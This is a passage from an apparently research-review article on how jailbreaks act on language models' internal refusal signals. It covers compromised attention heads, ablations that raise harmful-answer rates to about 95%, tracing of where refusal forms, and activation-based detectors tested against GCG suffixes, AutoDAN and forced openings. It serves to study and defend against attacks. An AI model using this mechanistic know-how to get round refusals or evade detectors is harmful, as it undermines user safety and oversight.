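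- Safety-aligned heads had an overlap below 0.5 and a higher average score under attack.

| Model | Pairs | Heads examined | Stable | Compromised | Safety-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 378 | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 176 | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-3-70B | 40 | 1,728 | 200 | 62 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, more than 60% of the compromised heads are in layers 0 to 3, and the safety-aligned heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The 70-billion-parameter model is similar, with compromised heads in layers 0 to 6 and safety-aligned heads in layers 8 to 20.

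The definition of "safety-aligned" heads doesn't require them to detect harm during an attack. These heads do distinguish plain harmful requests from harmless prompts, but their scores could rise under attack because they respond to the attack's wording. Heads whose response to harm stays about the same under attack belong to the stable group, which is larger.

The counts also depend heavily on the cut-off. In the two smaller models, a cut-off of 0.4 puts 7 to 9 heads in each of the compromised and safety-aligned groups, and a cut-off of 0.6 puts 40 to 51 in each. At 0.9, 414 of the 416 heads in Llama-3 fall into the two groups, half in each. Attacks therefore shift almost every head to some extent, and the two groups look more like the ends of a range than distinct types. The ranking of heads by overlap is more reliable than the labels, since it changed little when the team varied the amount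 of smoothing used to estimate the distributions.

A more serious gap is that the analysis includes only successful attacks. The classification therefore shows how heads respond to successful attack prompts, but not what distinguishes those prompts from unsuccessful ones. If the compromised heads scored just as low on failed attacks, their low scores could not explain why the other attacks succeeded.

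### Suppressing the compromised heads

Intervening on these heads provides stronger evidence that they matter. When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight compromised heads, Llama-3 answered 95.0% of harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and Llama-2 answered 81.6%. Suppressing all the compromised heads raised these rates to 99.5% and 83.7%. Suppressing the same number of random heads gave 4.0% in Llama-3 and 10.2% in Llama-2, so general disruption does not explain the effect.

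In the 70-billion-parameter model, suppressing eight heads raised the attack success rate only from about 6% to 7%, while suppressing 40 raised it to about 97%. This test used only 50 requests. The 40 heads were 2.3% of the 1,728 examined, close to the 1.9% suppressed in the smaller Llama-3 model (8 of 416).

The experiment shows that interfering with a few heads can be enough to prevent refusal, but it is less clear that attacks work this way. Although the paper describes the intervention as ablation, the intervention pushed the heads' outputs against refusal instead of just removing them. The team chose the strength of the push for its effect on the model's answers and did not match it to the drop that real attacks cause. The random heads may also have been in later layers than the compromised ones, which would matter because changes in earlier layers affect more of the model's computation.

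Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found that corrupting a head and removing it can have very different effects. When they made one head in Llama-2 spread its attention evenly over the prompt, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0.04 to 0.64. In small groups of heads selected for their effect across a whole dataset, evening out attention raised the rate by an average of 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.63 on another, while shrinking the heads' output almost to nothing raised it by only 0.02 and 0.00. A head with even attention still writes to the residual stream, but its output no longer reflects the most important words. The comparison is imperfect because the two interventions selected largely different heads, but it suggests that misleading output can damage refusal far more than missing output. Yin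 and colleagues' experiment does not show which of the two their result depends on.

The most useful further test would be to restore the compromised heads to their normal values during a successful attack and check whether the model refuses again. Yin and colleagues did not run this test, and they claim only that suppressing these heads is enough to cause a jailbreak. Real attacks could also work through other components.

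### Which tokens cause the change

A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its score can be divided exactly among them. Yin and colleagues divided the scores this way for the successful attacks, grouping the tokens into those from the original harmful request and those the attack added. They expressed each contribution in standard deviations from the head's average on harmless prompts.

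The request's tokens contributed almost nothing to either the compromised or the safety-aligned heads, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The difference came from the attack's tokens, which had a median contribution of about −1.5 in the compromised heads and +1.5 in the safety-aligned heads. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the corresponding medians were about −4 and +2.

The new finding is that the attack text accounts for nearly all of the change in scores. The direction of the change follows from how the team defined the two groups, which was by whether their scores fell or rose under attack.

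This helps to distinguish suppression from disconnection. The attack text pushed the compromised heads' scores well below the average for harmless prompts, which indicates active suppression, because disconnection alone would return the scores to roughly that average. Some disconnection also seems likely, since the request contributed close to zero even though these heads respond clearly to plain harmful requests. This is perhaps because a long attack prompt takes up much of the heads' attention.

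Yin and colleagues argue that the safety-aligned heads sustain an internal signal of harm, but under attack these heads respond mainly to the attack text and hardly at all to the harmful request. That response could still be useful for detecting jailbreaks, though it is weak evidence that the heads continue to recognise what the user is asking for. Attribution for harmless requests in the same attack wrappers would help settle the question, because heads that respond to harm should respond less to those prompts.

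The two compromised heads that the paper illustrates in detail are both in layer 0, where a head receives only the initial vector for each token, before any component has combined information from different words. Such a head can respond to particular words, but no earlier layer exists to supply it with a judgement about the whole request. Suppressing it may remove something that contributes to refusal without affecting any completed assessment of harm.

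### Other searches find different heads

Several teams disagree about where the most important safety-related heads are in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zhou and colleagues found the largest effect from a head in layer 2, which is consistent with the early position of the compromised heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found the most important heads in the middle to upper layers, including two in layer 12 and two in layer 16 (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, 2025). Yin and colleagues examined Llama-2 only up to layer 14, so they could not have found the heads in layer 16.

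The methods also measure different things. Huang and colleagues scored each head by how much it writes directly along the refusal direction, which favours heads near the layers where that direction is strong. Tracing the direction backwards can also give high scores to early heads that affect refusal only through later ones. Both kinds of head could belong to the same mechanism, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

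Huang and colleagues also found separate evidence that attacks weaken safety-related heads. The combined score of the eight highest-scoring heads for each prompt was consistently lower for jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests. Different attacks weakened different heads. One attack, which adapts its prompts to the target model, almost eliminated the contribution of a head in layer 12 but increased that of a head in layer 16. Yin and colleagues pooled several attack methods before sorting the heads, which may have hidden such differences.

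A head that clearly affects safety may have different functions in different models. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that prompts a model to continue a text, and identified heads whose removal made harmful answers more common. They then asked the model whether requests were harmful, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* had done. Llama-2 identified 89.0% of harmful requests with these heads intact and 51.5% with them removed, so the heads appear to help it recognise harm. Qwen2.5-7B still identified 97.1% with the heads removed, but only 44.6% with them amplified fivefold. Deng and colleagues conclude that these heads drive refusal in Qwen, since amplifying them made the model reject prompts instead of judging them.

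Yin and colleagues did not run such a test. They computed all their scores from the refusal direction, which does not separate a harm signal from a refusal signal, so the activity that remains during an attack could be either signal or a mixture of both.

In *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention*, Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025) compared harmful prompts to find heads that influence whether a response is harmful or safe. They aimed to build a defence that intervenes on selected heads. Because the other searches differ so much, such a defence may need a separate search for each model and tests against attacks that affect different heads.

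### A detector that uses the remaining signal

Yin and colleagues used the surviving activity to build a detector for harmful prompts. It measures each component's output along the original refusal direction at the end of the instruction, then scores that output relative to the component's average on harmless prompts. It uses only components whose scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.3, averages the highest of those scores, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. The detector does not use the compromised and safety-aligned labels or the directions traced back through the heads.

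The team describes the detector as training-free because it needs no changes to the model and no trained classifier. It still needs labelled examples to choose the components, the number of scores to average and the threshold. The number of scores averaged ranged from 38 of 952 candidates in Gemma-2-27B to 875 of 1,055 in Llama-3-8B, so in some models the detector relies on a broad pattern of activity rather than a few specialised components.

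The evaluation covered seven models and ten benchmarks, three of which contain adversarial prompts. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. F1 combines precision (the share of prompts assigned to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of prompts in that class that the detector finds). The table compares the detector on three of the models with three dedicated safety classifiers. The overall score weights the ten benchmarks by size.

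| System | Overall | SALAD-Bench | WildJailbreak | HarmBench-Adversarial | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, Llama-3-8B | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.804 |
| Detector, Gemma-2-27B | 0.798 | 0.966 | 0.854 | 0.925 | 0.437 |
| Detector, Llama-2-7B | 0.752 | 0.649 | 0.880 | 0.797 | 0.788 |
| WildGuard | 0.880 | 0.970 | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.877 | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.836 | 0.824 |
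| LlamaGuard4 | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.696 | 0.852 | 0.515 |

With Llama-3-8B, the detector had a slightly higher overall score than any of the dedicated classifiers. With each of the other six models, it scored below both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. SALAD-Bench accounts for about 39% of the overall score, so it strongly affects the ranking.

On most models, the detector was weak on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations between users and chatbots. It scored below WildGuard's 0.707 on five of the seven models, and its 0.437 on Gemma-2-27B barely beat the 0.423 from using the model's own refusals as a detector. This is possibly because the refusal direction comes from simple, explicit harmful instructions, which differ from much of the toxic language in ordinary conversation. Llama-3-8B was an exception, and its good result on ToxicChat explains its overall lead over WildGuard. Without that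 benchmark, WildGuard would lead by about 0.92 to 0.91. WildGuard also outperformed the Llama-3 detector on all three adversarial benchmarks.

The best evidence for a surviving signal comes from models that refuse few adversarial prompts. On SALAD-Bench, Gemma-2-2B's own refusals scored 0.270, while the detector scored 0.976 using the model's activations, so the activations evidently contained information that the refusals did not reflect. The evidence from Llama-2 is much weaker. Its detector scored slightly below the model's own refusals on both HarmBench-Adversarial (0.797 against 0.832) and WildJailbreak (0.880 against 0.885), although Llama-2 was one of the two main models in the study of attention heads.

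A good detection score does not show that the detector relies on information about harm. In the paper's token-level analysis of one role-play attack, which asked for a copyrighted film script, words identifying the film and the script raised the detector's score in all three models tested. Some words from the role-play also raised the score, and others lowered it. The detector appears to respond to both the harmful request and the role-play around it.

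The detector also raises many false alarms on harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse. On a benchmark of such prompts, the Llama-3 detector passed 41.8% and wrongly flagged the other 58.2%. That was better than relying on the model's own refusals, which passed 32.9%, or using two other training-free detectors, which passed 29.0% and 5.3%. But a 58.2% false alarm rate is still far too high for a system that blocks every flagged prompt.

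### Whether attacks bypass safety or break it

A summary for general readers on the website of the ICML conference states that jailbreaks mainly weaken the components that trigger refusal, while others "continue to recognize that the request is harmful". Yin and colleagues suggest that this is why a model may internally register a request as unsafe and still answer it. Their measurements of the middle layers support a more limited claim. The team averaged the size of the heads' activity along the refusal direction, ignoring whether it was positive or negative:

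| Model | Plain harmful request | Successful attack | Attack with safety-aligned heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |

The attacks reduced this activity by 44% in Llama-2, 28% in Llama-3-8B and 11% in Llama-3-70B. Much of the activity remained, but the loss in the two smaller models was still substantial. The results therefore fit one version of the abstract, in which attacks do not "comprehensively eliminate" safety features, better than another, which omits "comprehensively".

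Some of the remaining activity may also be ordinary activity rather than a safety signal, since the comparison has no figure for harmless prompts. The measure also ignores the sign of each head's score. If one head scores +0.3 and another scores −0.3, their effects on refusal cancel out, but the average size is still 0.3. An attack could therefore reverse many heads' contributions without reducing this measure.

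Suppressing the safety-aligned heads lowered the remaining activity by 18% in Llama-2, 14% in Llama-3-8B and 15% in Llama-3-70B, so most of it comes from elsewhere, perhaps from the larger group of stable heads. Because the team reports no random-head control for this experiment, even this modest reduction may not be specific to the safety-aligned heads.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) found evidence that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harmfulness. A direction it extracted from one class of jailbreak also helped to counter quite different classes, which suggests that many attacks share a mechanism. A reduced harm signal can still be strong enough for a detector to find, so the reduction is compatible with the detection scores. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that attacks leave recognition of harm largely untouched.

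Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two levels of the model. Attack text reduces the compromised heads' contribution to refusal, which is suppression and therefore a form of override. Across the whole model, some signal associated with harmful requests remains. Yin and colleagues call the combination a bypass because the remaining signal does not prevent the harmful answer. But a safety mechanism that remains partly active has not necessarily been avoided, especially when the same experiments show the attack suppressing another part of it.

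Because Yin and colleagues measure heads along a single refusal direction, their results could have other explanations. Joad and colleagues found that the directions for safety and content-policy refusals were closer to one another than to those for other kinds of refusal. Even so, a head that looks compromised along one direction could remain active along another, and a head that looks stable could lose a contribution that the chosen direction does not measure. Yin and colleagues note that their method could trace several directions, but they have not done so. Their main experiments also cover only two Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the 40 successful attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model are too few to establish how the division between heads changes with scale.

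## When the refusal signal appears and where it fades

Sorting attention heads by their response to attacks shows which heads keep a signal, but not where in the text the signal forms. This matters for detection because an attacker controls only some of the tokens. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the location with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that tests one token position and a few layers at a time. They conclude that refusal builds up just after the harmful word and has partly faded by the last token, so a detector that reads only the last token misses the strongest part of the signal.

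### Tracing refusal through a sentence

Hu and colleagues wrote pairs of requests that differ in one key word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They patched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's residual stream from its run on the harmful request into its run on the harmless one, one token at a time and across three consecutive layers. They then checked whether the model refused the harmless request.

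The team recorded how strongly the model predicted the words "I'm sorry" and whether it went on to write a full refusal. The full reply matters because, under some patches, the model wrote "I'm" but continued with "happy" and a friendly answer. As a simple check on the method, patching the tokens before the key word changes nothing, because the two requests and their activations are identical up to that point.

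From the key word onwards, the effect of patching goes through three phases, which the team calls the refusal trajectory:

- **Trigger.** Patching the harmful word itself causes refusal even in the earliest layers. This is expected, since a patch there amounts to replacing "cake" with "bomb".
- **Construction.** At the next token, patching the early layers does almost nothing, but patching the middle layers has the strongest effect. By then, attention heads have had a chance to copy information from the harmful word.
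- **Attenuation.** The effect weakens over the following tokens. It partly recovers at the last token but stays below the earlier peak.

The same pattern appeared when the team combined 40 pairs, lining them up at the harmful word. Patching worked in deeper layers for tokens further from that word.

A larger test used 160 pairs and added Llama-3.2-3B. Llama refused in more than 60% of cases when the team patched only the token just after the harmful word, but in only about 30% when they patched only the last token. Widening the patch to six tokens made the last position slightly more effective, but the prompts were so short that a six-token patch at the end often included the token after the harmful word.

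These experiments show where the activations contain enough information to cause a refusal, but the refusal signal may form elsewhere. A patch carries over everything that differs between the two requests, including the topic. If a patch adds information about a bomb in the middle of a sentence, the model could still compute its refusal later, at the template tokens. The token after the harmful word would then carry a harm signal, which would fit the finding in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that refusal forms after the instruction ends.

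The weaker effect at the last token may also have a simpler explanation. A patch near the harmful word can influence every later token, while a patch at the last token can influence only that token and the reply, which can still draw on the earlier, unpatched tokens about a cake. The last token might therefore carry a strong refusal signal even though patching it has less effect.

### Why a suffix cannot erase the request

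The tracing experiments used only plain requests. To argue that the signal survives an attack, Hu and colleagues rely on the causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later ones. The activation at token $i$ and layer $l$ therefore depends only on the text up to that token:

$$h_i^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

The argument then takes four steps:

1. A model registers a plain request as harmful, and this shows in its activations at the request's tokens.
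2. An attacker adds a suffix, leaving the request and everything before it unchanged.
3. The activations at the request's tokens depend only on that unchanged text, so they keep exactly the same values at every layer.
4. Any harm signal at those tokens therefore survives, even if the suffix makes the model comply.

A suffix can therefore act only at its own tokens, at the template tokens after it, or during the reply. If the model registers the harm at the request's tokens when there is no suffix, it also does so when the suffix is added. The attack could still work by disconnection, suppression or outweighing.

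Kwon lists suffixes among the attacks that weaken or displace the harm signal in the prompt. This can be consistent with the earlier claim, because Kwon measured the signal at the last token of the prompt, which comes after the suffix. Forced opening words come after the whole prompt, so they cannot change the signal even at that token.

The guarantee is also less useful when the harmful word ends the request. The attacker can then choose the next token, where patching had the strongest effect, because it belongs to the suffix.

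### Templates and encoded text

The argument fails when an attack puts text before the request, because every token of the request can then attend to that text and all of the request's activations may change. Hu and colleagues extend their reasoning to AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to write fluent scenarios, but much of an AutoDAN prompt usually comes before the request. Experiments are needed to determine whether the refusal signal survives such a template. One direct test would be to patch the request's activations from a successful role-play attack into a harmless request and check whether they still cause refusal.

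*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) gives some evidence that a signal survives jailbreak templates. Doda trained probes on the last-token activations of plain harmful and benign prompts, then tested them on harmful requests inside templates. The probes detected about 95% of the plain harmful requests in each model. With templates, detection fell to 72.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, 86.9% in Mistral-7B and 63.6% in OLMo3-7B. Doda could locate the request by matching its tokens in 279 of the 696 jailbreaks that the probes missed. In all 279, the same probe detected harm at those tokens.

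That result is poor evidence that the model still represents the request as harmful, because the probe also gave a high score to at least one token in every harmless prompt from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that sound dangerous. Doda got better results by modelling how activations change across the user's entire text. This method recovered 90% to 95% of the missed jailbreaks but wrongly flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts.

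If the model doesn't decode an encoded request while reading it, its activations may contain no harm signal for the causal mask to preserve. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend decoding such inputs before checking them. The most dangerous case is probably a model that decodes the request only while writing its answer, after a detector has checked the prompt.

### A detector that searches every token

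Hu and colleagues used their tracing results to design SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator). Its input is the residual stream at every token from a block of middle layers (10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B). These activations form a grid, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. Small learned convolutional filters slide over the grid and respond to particular patterns. Each filter covers three adjacent layers and two, three or five adjacent tokens.

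Max pooling then keeps each filter's highest value across the prompt, and a final linear layer combines these values into a score. Suppose a filter gives 0.9 at one token and 0.1 at nine others. The maximum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.18. If an attack adds 90 tokens where the filter gives 0.1, the maximum stays at 0.9 but the mean falls to 0.108.

Replacing max pooling with mean pooling on Llama lowered detection of AutoDAN from 100% to 0%, and of GCG, a widely used method for optimising suffixes, from 85.4% to 75.4%. Shrinking every filter to one layer and one token lowered the two rates much less, to 98.0% and 80.0%. SALO's performance therefore seems to depend mainly on checking every token and keeping the highest value, and less on patterns across neighbouring tokens and layers.

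The team trained SALO on about 5,500 harmful and benign prompts, after removing known jailbreaks and prompts longer than 400 tokens. They set its threshold to give a 10% false positive rate on XSTest. The table compares SALO's detection rates with those of a linear probe at the same false positive rate, and shows how often each model refused without a detector.

| Model | Attack | Model refused | Linear probe | SALO |
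|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (plain request) | 97.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Forced opening words | 24.8% | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 71.2% | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AutoDAN | 55.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Mistral-7B | None (plain request) | 65.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Forced opening words | 15.0% | 68.1% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 44.6% | 71.0% | 96.5% |
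| Mistral-7B | AutoDAN | 3.2% | 32.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (plain request) | 96.9% | 93.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Forced opening words | 39.8% | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 88.3% | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AutoDAN | 54.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

SALO's lead over the probe varies widely by model and attack. On GCG, it is 5.4 points for Qwen, 21.2 for Llama and 25.5 for Mistral. Its largest lead is 66.8 points, on AutoDAN for Mistral, but the two detectors are almost equal on AutoDAN for the other models. Which detector better separates harmful from harmless XSTest prompts also depends on the model. SALO's AUROC is higher than the probe's on Qwen (0.946 against 0.930), almost the same on Llama, and lower on Mistral (0.932 against 0.970).

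A perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, caught every GCG prompt on all three models. It caught at most 67.2% of AutoDAN prompts on any model and none on Mistral, so SALO's main practical advantage is that it also detects attacks written in fluent language.

GCG lowered SALO's detection rate on every model, by 2.5 to 12.9 percentage points compared with plain requests. The suffix leaves the request's activations unchanged, but it can still lower the score because the final layer may give some filters negative weights. Suppose the score is twice filter A's maximum minus filter B's maximum, and the request produces maxima of 3 and 1, for a score of 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. If a suffix token raises filter B's maximum to 4, the score falls to 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. A detector with a threshold of 4 would flag the plain request but miss the attack. When an attacker optimised suffixes against SALO itself,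 SALO still flagged 84.3% of 70 prompts, and only 7% of the attempts produced harmful content.

### Detecting the attacks that succeed

The detection rates in the table cover all attempts, including those that the model refused anyway. On Llama, only 11.7% of GCG attempts got past refusal, but SALO missed 14.6% of all GCG attempts, so the prompts it missed could include every successful attack. On Qwen, we can conclude only that SALO caught at least 59% of successful GCG attacks. The evidence from Mistral is much stronger because most attacks on it succeeded. SALO must have caught at least 94% of the successful GCG attacks on Mistral and nearly 99% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. These minimums assume that the refusal and detection rates come from the same prompts.

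Jailbreaks that succeed can be harder to detect than those that fail. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a score for harmful intent from a model's attention patterns. On Llama-3.1-8B, wrapping requests in jailbreaks reduced the score's AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803. Of 100 wrapped harmful requests, the 27 that obtained a harmful answer tended to score lower than the 73 that did not. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure only 22% of the time.

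As a result, a filter with a nominal false positive rate of 5% blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with other internal measures and on other models. SALO uses different information and may not have this problem, but checking would require separate detection rates for successful and failed attacks.

### Whether SALO detects refusal or harmful content

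SALO's training labels record whether a prompt is harmful, not whether the model refuses it, although Hu and colleagues describe SALO as detecting the model's internal intention to refuse. Mistral refused only 65.0% of plain harmful requests while SALO flagged 99.0%, so at least 34% were flagged but not refused, as would also happen with a detector of harmful content.

The team gives one example that suggests the score tracks refusal rather than harm. A request to review a product that the writer had never used received a low score, and the model complied. They argue that the score was low because the model had little tendency to refuse. But a dishonest review is much less harmful than most of the other requests, so a harm detector could also give it a low score.

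Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by comparing harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses with harmful requests that it accepts without an attack. A refusal detector should score the wrongly refused requests higher, while a harm detector should score them lower.

The team's comparison with fixed directions gives a little more evidence about what attacks suppress. They built one detector from the difference of means at the last token, the same method used to find the refusal direction. On Qwen, it caught 50.4% of plain harmful requests and none of the GCG attacks, which suggests that the suffixes weaken the signal at that token. On Llama, it caught only 13.3% of plain harmful requests, so its 0.4% detection rate for GCG reveals little about the attack. This kind of direction cannot separate harm from refusal, so the drop on Qwen does not show which signal weakened.

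### A late decline across layers

A signal can also fade between layers at a single token. Hoffend (2025), a student researcher writing on LessWrong, studied this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each of 300 tests used a base prompt, a variant and a paraphrase of the base. At each layer $l$, Hoffend calculated:

$$S_l = d_l(\text{base}, \text{variant}) - d_l(\text{base}, \text{paraphrase})$$

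Here $d_l$ is the cosine distance between two prompts' activations at a single token appended to each prompt. A positive score means the variant differs from the base more than ordinary rewording would explain.

For plain harmful requests, the average score rose until layers 75 to 77 and then fell by 6% to 13% before the output. For 60 jailbreak prompts, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%. One possible reading is that the model recognises an attack in its middle layers and a later process overrides that recognition, but Hoffend gives three other explanations:

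- Jailbreaks have an unusual structure, such as fake system tags or role-play framing, which the model may process differently whatever the topic.
- The model may switch from treating the prompt as a harmful request to treating it as an instruction to follow.
- Jailbreaks may simply be less predictable text, and the decline may reflect how the model resolves its uncertainty.

Hoffend did not test harmless prompts with jailbreak-like formatting, which would help to check the first explanation.

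The scores for plain harmful requests and jailbreaks may also measure different things, because their base prompts differ. In the published examples of plain harmful requests, the base is harmless and the variant is harmful, so the score partly reflects harm. In the published jailbreak example, the base is already harmful, and the variant wraps it in a fake system instruction. If that example is typical, the jailbreak score measures the effect of the wrapper. The 51% decline would then mean that the plain and wrapped requests become more alike near the output, which could also happen if the model were about to refuse both.

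The difference usually remains despite the decline. In 286 of the 300 tests, the average score was clearly higher in layers above 50 than in layers up to 20, so at least 46 of the 60 jailbreaks showed this pattern.

### Reasoning models

In a reasoning model, the refusal signal can also change as the model writes out its reasoning. Researchers have found that the signal drops sharply at the end of the reasoning in several models with weak safety training, but this pattern does not hold for reasoning models in general.

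*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the prompt and reasoning. In models that performed worse on safety tests, the probe's refusal score for harmful requests rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and fell abruptly at the last few tokens, which are mainly the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which performed better on those tests, showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and increased refusals.

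The team traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, whose output lowers the refusal score. Removing the heads selected by a 3% cut-off reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. This is evidence for suppression, since a broken connection would not require heads that lower the score. But the team trained the probe on harmful requests that the model refused and everyday requests that it answered, so the probe could not separate refusal from harmful content. The high scores during reasoning may only reflect that the model still represents the request as harmful.

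Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that the refusal signal drops at the start of the reasoning. They studied three models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, all also studied in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They compared each with an ordinary chat model from the same family, using refusal directions taken from the chat model. The two signals were similar while the models read a harmful request, but the reasoning model's signal fell sharply at the first token it generated. The gap between the models widened by 189% of the average signal size for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair, and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

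The first token clearly affects the outcome, since forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word reduced harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the smaller Qwen model. It is less clear that the drop in the refusal signal explains why the models comply. Most of their replies began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they ended in refusal. A chat model is already writing its refusal at that point, so its signal would probably differ from a reasoning model's whether or not the reasoning model eventually refuses.

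Kwon found a similar problem when measuring the harm direction at the start of a chat model's reply. The reading was 2.80 with no forced opening, 0.22 with an agreeable one, and −0.82 with a harmless, unrelated one. Measurements at these positions therefore partly reflect the words that are there.

Comparing reasoning that ends in refusal with reasoning that ends in compliance avoids some of this difficulty. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) makes this comparison in four models from the Qwen, Olmo, Phi and GPT-OSS families. A probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, although the token itself predicted the outcome little better than chance. The separation between the two outcomes weakened in the middle of the reasoning and recovered at the end.

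That recovery is compatible with a late drop in the refusal signal. If the signal falls only when the model is going to comply, the gap between its values for compliance and refusal will widen. But Ri and colleagues also found that after the first 20% of the reasoning, generating new continuations rarely changed the outcome. A drop at the end may therefore result from an outcome that was largely settled earlier.

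Models differ in how early their reasoning settles whether they will refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts for which the outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, then regenerated the rest of the text from different points. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request, the model almost always complied after an opening that treated the task as its own problem, and always refused after one that noted someone else was asking. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

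Whether the model refuses also depends partly on the reasoning it has written. In the same Llama model, *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that altering activations reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place and 70% when the researchers removed it. The figure rose to 94% when the model rewrote its reasoning under the altered activations. With the rewritten reasoning in place, 48% of this effect remained after the researchers stopped altering the activations, so a low refusal signal at the end of the reasoning may partly result from what the model has already written.

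## Circuits that push the model to comply

A jailbreak can succeed by weakening the model's refusal signal, or by strengthening the components that favour compliance until they outweigh it. Researchers have found such components in several models, and removing or rescaling them restores some refusals. Some attacks therefore probably work by outweighing the refusal signal, though most of the experiments can't distinguish this from suppressing it.

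### Finding the connections that produce agreement

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for the part of Llama-2-7B-Chat that makes it agree to a jailbroken request. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and added suffixes from an improved version of GCG, so that the model's reply would begin "Sure, here is". They used two datasets, one on hacking and stealing and the other on a wider range of harms. They used 100 prompts to find a circuit and 50 more to test it.

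They treated the model as a graph in which each attention head and feed-forward layer is a node, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node's input. A head has three separate inputs, two that set its attention weights and one that supplies the information it copies. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,592,881 edges.

Removing the edges one at a time would take more than 1.5 million runs per prompt. Edge attribution patching estimates every effect from two forward passes and one backward pass, using a first-order approximation:

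$$L(\text{edge carries } e') - L(\text{edge carries } e) \approx (e' - e)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is low when the model gives the expected answer a high probability. The edge normally carries $e$, and $e'$ is the replacement, which Mehrbod and colleagues set to zero. Suppose an edge carries (2, −1) and the gradient of the loss is (−0.3, 0.1). The score is (−2, 1) · (−0.3, 0.1) = 0.7. Removing the edge should therefore raise the loss, so the edge supports the answer "Sure". Another edge, which carries (1, 2) with a gradient of (0.2, 0.1), scores −0.4, so it works against that answer.

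The team built circuits from the edges with the largest scores, regardless of sign. Both edges in the example could therefore enter the circuit, although only one of them pushes towards compliance. Anomaly detectors can also use this kind of score to look for unusual computation, which doesn't require knowing what each edge does.

Subnetwork probing, the team's second method, searches for a whole set of edges instead of scoring each one separately. It gives every edge a learnable parameter that controls whether a mask keeps or removes it, then adjusts all the parameters $\theta$ together:

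$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_M(x),\, y)\big] + \Omega(\theta)$$

The function $f_M$ is the model with mask $M$ applied, and $y$ is the expected answer. The first term rewards masks that preserve the model's behaviour, and $\Omega$ penalises keeping many edges. In practice, the team trained the masks to match the full model's output probabilities because this was easier to optimise.

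Circuits found by edge attribution patching reproduced the jailbroken behaviour poorly when they contained less than 10% of the edges, while learned masks of similar size reproduced it well. One likely reason is that edge attribution patching scores each edge as if all the others stayed in place, but a circuit this small removes most of them. The main experiment therefore used learned masks.

### Removing the circuit for one token

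Mehrbod and colleagues removed a circuit containing 5% of the edges, or about 80,000, while the model generated the first token of its reply. They then restored the edges and let the model finish the reply. For comparison, they started other replies with a random token. The table shows the share of jailbroken requests that the model refused.

| Source of the first token | Wider range of harms | Hacking and stealing |
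|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.30 | 0.28 |
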